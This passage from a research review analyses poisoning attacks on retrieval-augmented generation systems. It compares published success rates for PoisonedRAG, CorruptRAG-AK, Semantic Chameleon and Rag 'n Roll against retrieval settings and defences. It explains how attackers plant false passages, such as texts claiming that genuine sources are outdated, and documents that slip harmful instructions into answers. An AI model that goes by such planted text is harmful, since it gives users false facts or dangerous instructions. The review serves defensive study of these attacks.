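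Results on Natural Questions show why the attacker has to target both retrieval and the answer. When Wang and colleagues optimised only for Llama3's answer, retrieval and false answers were both at 72%. Nearly every retrieved passage produced a false answer, but more than a quarter of the passages were not retrieved. Joint optimisation achieved 99% retrieval and 92% false answers. LIAR, an earlier method that optimises for retrieval and the answer in turn, reached 89%, or 94% when it ran for twice as long. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from targeting both steps, and combining them in a single calculation mainly saves time.

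These rates are far above any in *Rag 'n Roll*, but the attacker also knows much more. To use the method, the attacker needs access to the genuine passages that compete with the planted one. When Wang and colleagues replaced these with invented passages during optimisation, success on MS MARCO fell to 62% with Llama3 and 58% with Qwen2, not far above the starting point. With a different embedding model, it was 41% and 37%.

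The optimised strings are also fragile. Random changes to about 5% of the input text reduced their success rate with Llama3 from 94% to 53%. Strings built for Llama3 changed Qwen2's answer in 41% of cases, compared with 27% for unoptimised passages in the same set-up. The gain over unoptimised passages was only two percentage points against GPT-4o. An attacker who doesn't know which model writes the answers, as in *Rag 'n Roll*, would lose most of the advantage of optimising.

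## How competing documents and system settings change the success rate

The amount of correct text competing with a planted chunk depends on how many genuine documents cover the topic, how many documents the attacker plants, and K.

### The number of chunks in the prompt

Suppose an attacker copies the question into an article that gives a false date for Waterloo, and one chunk of it ranks first. Genuine chunks giving 1815 rank second and fifth. With K = 1, the model receives only the false date. With K = 3, it receives one chunk for each date. With K = 6, it receives two genuine chunks and one false one, unless more chunks from the false article also rank in the top six.

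De Stefano and colleagues tried K = 1, 3, 9 and 12 as well as the default of 6. Lower values generally produced more malicious responses, especially with optimised documents. A trigger helps a chunk rank among the top results, and when K is small, few other chunks are retrieved alongside it.

Retrieving more texts (a larger K) helps against poisoning only if the lower-ranked texts contain the correct answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that most attacks on Natural Questions worked about equally well at every K they tried. For most questions, the system retrieved only one text with the correct answer, so a larger K mainly added irrelevant material.

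### More documents on each side

De Stefano and colleagues also varied the number of documents, using 20 of their questions and the default settings. For each question, they used Google to find five web pages that answered it and had GPT-4 write five more versions of the false article. None of the false articles had a trigger. With six false articles in the knowledge base, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time against one genuine page, 55% against two and 45% against four.

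With only 20 questions, each accounts for five percentage points, so the drop from 60% to 55% is one question and the drop from 60% to 45% is three. The 95% Wilson interval is about 39% to 78% for the 60% rate and 26% to 66% for the 45% rate. Extra genuine documents plausibly lower the success rate, but the sample is too small to tell by how much.

The finding that two unoptimised documents do about as well as one optimised document comes from the same test. Instead of adding a trigger, an attacker can have a language model write a second version of the false article. Each version is on the right topic, so its chunks compete for the same six places. The comparison is rough because the figures for optimised documents come from all 119 questions.

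### Why PoisonedRAG reaches 97%

Some attacks on RAG have much higher published success rates. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports 97% on Natural Questions with Google's PaLM 2, although the knowledge base held 2.7 million texts. In the version for attackers who can't see inside the retriever, GPT-4 writes a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. The attacker checks that a model given only this passage repeats the false answer, and tries again if it doesn't. The attacker then puts a copy of the question in front of the passage, as in Query+.

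They planted five such passages for each of 100 questions, and the system retrieved five texts per question. On average, 96% of the retrieved texts were planted, so the model received almost no correct text.

Zou and colleagues also tested fixed numbers of planted passages among the five texts. The attack succeeded 48% of the time with one planted passage, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. These rates are inclusive, since the scoring only checked whether the false answer appeared. The rate for one passage is below the 58.0% for Query+ in *Rag 'n Roll*, so the two studies' findings differ much less than their headline figures do.

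Query+ had an average of 2.6 of the six chunks in the prompt, so based on the PoisonedRAG figures, its success rate should have been higher. One likely reason it wasn't is that some of those chunks may not have mentioned the false answer, whereas every PoisonedRAG passage is short and states it.

Retrieving many more texts weakened PoisonedRAG but did not stop it. With 50 texts retrieved per question (K = 50) and five planted passages, about a tenth of the retrieved text was false, yet the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. The longer prompt also makes every answer more expensive.

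### Adding correct documents

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of extra correct text on a larger scale in their benchmark, RAG Security Bench. They had GPT-4o-mini write either 5 or 30 additional texts supporting the correct answer to each of 100 questions. The system retrieved five texts, and GPT-4o-mini wrote and judged the answers. The table gives the results on Natural Questions for PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG-AK. CorruptRAG-AK was designed to work with a single planted text, but both attacks planted five per question here.

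| Attack | Correct texts added per question | False answers | Correct answers | Planted share of retrieved texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 0 | 62% | 27% | 96% |
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | 11% | 65% | 48% |
| PoisonedRAG | 30 | 3% | 89% | 19% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 0 | 88% | 4% | 95% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 5 | 50% | 36% | 40% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 30 | 20% | 74% | 17% |

With five correct texts added, PoisonedRAG's planted texts still filled nearly half the places in the prompt, but the attack succeeded only 11% of the time. In the original PoisonedRAG study, it succeeded 76% of the time with two planted passages out of five. The other three passages were probably mostly irrelevant, whereas most of the other texts in Rag 'n Roll contained the correct answer. The models also differed, but the content of the other texts seems to matter at least as much as the number of planted ones.

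The benchmark probably overestimates how much an operator could gain by adding documents. Zhang and colleagues knew which questions the attacker would target, and they put a copy of the question in front of every correct text, the same technique the attacker uses. An operator who doesn't know the questions could only add more material on likely topics. The benefit was smaller in the 20-question test, which used more realistic web pages.

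#### Why the PoisonedRAG figure is lower

Even without added texts, PoisonedRAG's success rate was only 62% in the benchmark, compared with 97% originally. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the models. PaLM 2 was no longer available, and they used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini to write the false passages. It often failed to produce a working passage within the maximum number of attempts. When GPT-4.1 wrote the passages instead, the success rate rose to 84%.

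The choice of model doesn't explain the whole gap. When GPT-4 both wrote the passages and answered the questions, the benchmark found a success rate of 80%. Zou and colleagues had reported 97% with GPT-4 in both roles, or 92% when they checked the answers by hand. The two teams also used different questions, instructions to the model and scoring methods.

#### An attack on the competing documents

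CorruptRAG-AK held up better because its text gives the model a reason to reject the other documents. In the Waterloo example, the text would say that many outdated sources wrongly give 1815 and that the latest data confirm 2020. The attacker has a language model rewrite this claim as a natural-sounding passage and again puts a copy of the question in front of it. The attacker needs to know the correct answer, but not how many documents contain it.

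The researchers introduced the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. With one planted text per question, it succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 69% for PoisonedRAG. When the researchers added five correct texts per question and retrieved ten, CorruptRAG-AK still reached 81%, while PoisonedRAG fell to 14%. The benchmark's figure of 50% is lower, probably in part because its system retrieved only five texts, so the correct texts displaced more of the planted ones. Five of the researchers worked on both papers, so a test by another group would be useful.

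The CorruptRAG-AK texts are also hard to filter out by looking for commands. When asked to find texts containing explicit instructions, GPT-4o-mini flagged only 10% of them, compared with 95% of ordinary planted commands.

### Individual settings

De Stefano and colleagues tested the other settings by changing one at a time and leaving the rest at their defaults. They plotted most of the results without giving exact numbers.

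Chunk size and overlap made little difference. Rag 'n Roll tested chunks of 400 to 1,800 characters and overlaps of 0 to 800. Larger values slightly increased the share of correct answers, with and without an attack. A longer chunk gives the model more context around a fact, but it does so for the false article as well as the genuine one.

The researchers did not vary the download step, reasoning that it leaves the text unchanged. This is reasonable for Wikipedia articles, but software that loads web pages may strip out markup and hidden text. That could remove a hidden command, though a visible false date would remain.

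#### The retriever

Embedding models generally did better than BM25 word matching, and the larger of the embedding models offered the best balance of accuracy and resistance to attack. De Stefano and colleagues also tested a hybrid retriever but did not single it out as a defence.

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, recommends hybrid retrieval as a first line of defence. The study's attack uses two documents. One looks mostly harmless and links an ordinary topic to the attacker's, and the other contains harmful instructions, such as how to switch off a login check. An optimiser changes up to 15% of the words to bring the pair closer to the target question in the embedding model. In tests on 67,941 computer security posts, an embedding retriever returned both documents in 19 of 50 attacks, and a hybrid retriever in none.

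This protection has limits. When Thornton also optimised the documents for word matching, 20% to 44% of the attacks still got both documents retrieved, though on a smaller sample of posts. On a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, the hybrid and embedding retrievers both returned the two documents every time. Those attacks counted as failures only because the documents also appeared for harmless questions, so they were not stealthy. A false article about Waterloo shares many words with a question about Waterloo, so word matching is unlikely to lower its rank.

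#### The re-ranker

Two of the three re-rankers tested in *Rag 'n Roll* performed about the same as no re-ranker. The third, BGE, seemed to reduce successful attacks, but it also cut the share of correct answers by about half when there was no attack, which would be a drop from 74.8% to roughly 37%. De Stefano and colleagues do not explain this drop, which is large enough that it might point to a fault in the set-up.

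TrustRAG, the filtering defence that Dahal and Xiong examined, has a similar drawback. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it reduced CorruptRAG-AK's success on Natural Questions from 88% to 4%. But the filter often discarded every retrieved text, even when all were genuine. In most settings, accuracy was more than 20% lower than that of an undefended system with no attack.

#### Combining the chunks into an answer

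De Stefano and colleagues tested four ways of turning the chunks into an answer, all from LangChain:

- "Stuff", the default, puts all the chunks into one prompt.
- "Refine" drafts an answer from the first chunk and revises it with each later one.
- "Map reduce" writes a separate answer for each chunk, then merges them.
- "Map re-rank" also answers from each chunk separately, but scores the answers and keeps the best.

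Map reduce answered only about 20% of the questions correctly with a clean knowledge base, so it is unusable here regardless of its effect on attacks. The other three methods performed similarly to one another. With map re-rank, the model never compares two conflicting chunks, so a confident answer from a false chunk can become the final answer.

Temperature and top-p, two settings that control randomness, had no marked effect. Zou and colleagues found the same for temperature. PoisonedRAG still succeeded 97% of the time with PaLM 2 when the temperature was 1.0 instead of 0.1.

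#### Deciding when to search

Zou and colleagues used PoisonedRAG to attack an agent that, unlike the fixed pipeline in *Rag 'n Roll*, writes its own search queries and can search repeatedly. The attack succeeded on 72% of Natural Questions items, 58% of HotpotQA items and 52% of MS MARCO items, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% in a fixed pipeline. The agent's queries may not match the question copied into the planted texts.

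Zhang and colleagues found strong resistance in FLARE, a design that answers from the model's memory when the model is confident and searches only otherwise. This protects answers about well-known facts, such as the date of the Battle of Waterloo, but it would not help Alice, because the model never learned Bob's email address in training.

### The answering model

De Stefano and colleagues compared Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the choice of model only marginally affected attacks. Later comparisons found larger differences. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models and found all of them vulnerable, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was markedly more resistant than the others, especially to attacks that planted a false answer chosen by the attacker.

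Thornton tested five models on 15 scenarios each, placing the two attack documents directly in the prompt with five harmless ones. The attack succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3 (46.7%) and in 14 of 15 with Llama 4 (93.3%). The 95% Wilson intervals are wide, about 25% to 70% for GPT-5.3 and 70% to 99% for Llama 4. The gap between these two models is probably real, but 15 scenarios are too few to rank the models in between. GPT-5.3 also ran at a higher temperature than the others because its provider requires it.

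An attack counted as successful in these figures if the model's answer contained usable harmful instructions from the planted document, not if the model believed a false date. A model could therefore resist by refusing to help with the request, but refusing does not protect against a false fact that looks harmless. The models' ranking also depends on the measure. GPT-5.3 had the lowest attack success rate, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest safety violations, at one scenario in 15.

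### The combined configuration

De Stefano and colleagues finally combined the settings that had looked best individually. They used GPT-4, the larger embedding model, chunks of 1,200 characters with an overlap of 600, K = 12, no re-ranker and a temperature of 0. The table compares this configuration with the default when triggers were placed directly before the false answer.

| Attack | Strict success, default → combined | Inclusive success, default → combined | Correct answer only, default → combined |
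|---|---|---|---|
| Query+ | 38.7% → 31.9% | 58.0% → 36.1% | 38.7% → 61.3% |
| IDEM | 37.0% → 30.3% | 53.0% → 37.0% | 35.3% → 57.1% |
| PAT | 24.4% → 22.7% | 42.0% → 23.5% | 42.0% → 70.6% |
| ASC, aggressive | 18.5% → 16.8% | 33.6% → 16.8% | 49.6% → 76.5% |
| ASC, natural | 18.5% → 18.5% | 31.9% → 21.0% | 47.9% → 72.3% |
| Unoptimised document | 19.3% → 21.0% | 37.8% → 25.2% | 42.9% → 68.9% |

Rag 'n Roll concludes that the settings were "largely ineffective" as a defence. The strict rates support this, since none fell by more than seven points and the rate for unoptimised documents rose slightly, but the inclusive rates do not. For Query+, the number of responses containing the false answer fell from 69 to 43 out of 119. Most of that drop came from ambiguous responses, which contain both answers and fell from 23 to 5, while malicious ones fell only from 46 to 38. In place of the ambiguous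 responses, the combined system usually gave the correct answer.

The Phi3 rewrite was the most successful attack on this configuration, at 42.9% strict and 44.6% inclusive, even though it had the fewest planted chunks in the prompt, an average of 2.7 out of 12 compared with 3.9 for Query+. The prominence of the false answer in its articles may have mattered more than the number of chunks.

The abstract of *Rag 'n Roll* says that the most successful combination of settings severely undermines functionality. That description fits the BGE re-ranker but not the combined configuration, which gave more correct answers than the default under every attack in the table. Under aggressive ASC, it answered 76.5% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the default system did without an attack.

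De Stefano and colleagues don't report how the combined configuration performs with a clean knowledge base, so some of the improvement may come from a generally more accurate system, since GPT-4 probably knew more of the answers from training than Llama3-8B did. They also chose the settings and tested the combination on the same 119 questions, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. Because they changed the model, retriever, K and chunking together, it is unclear which change reduced the ambiguous answers.
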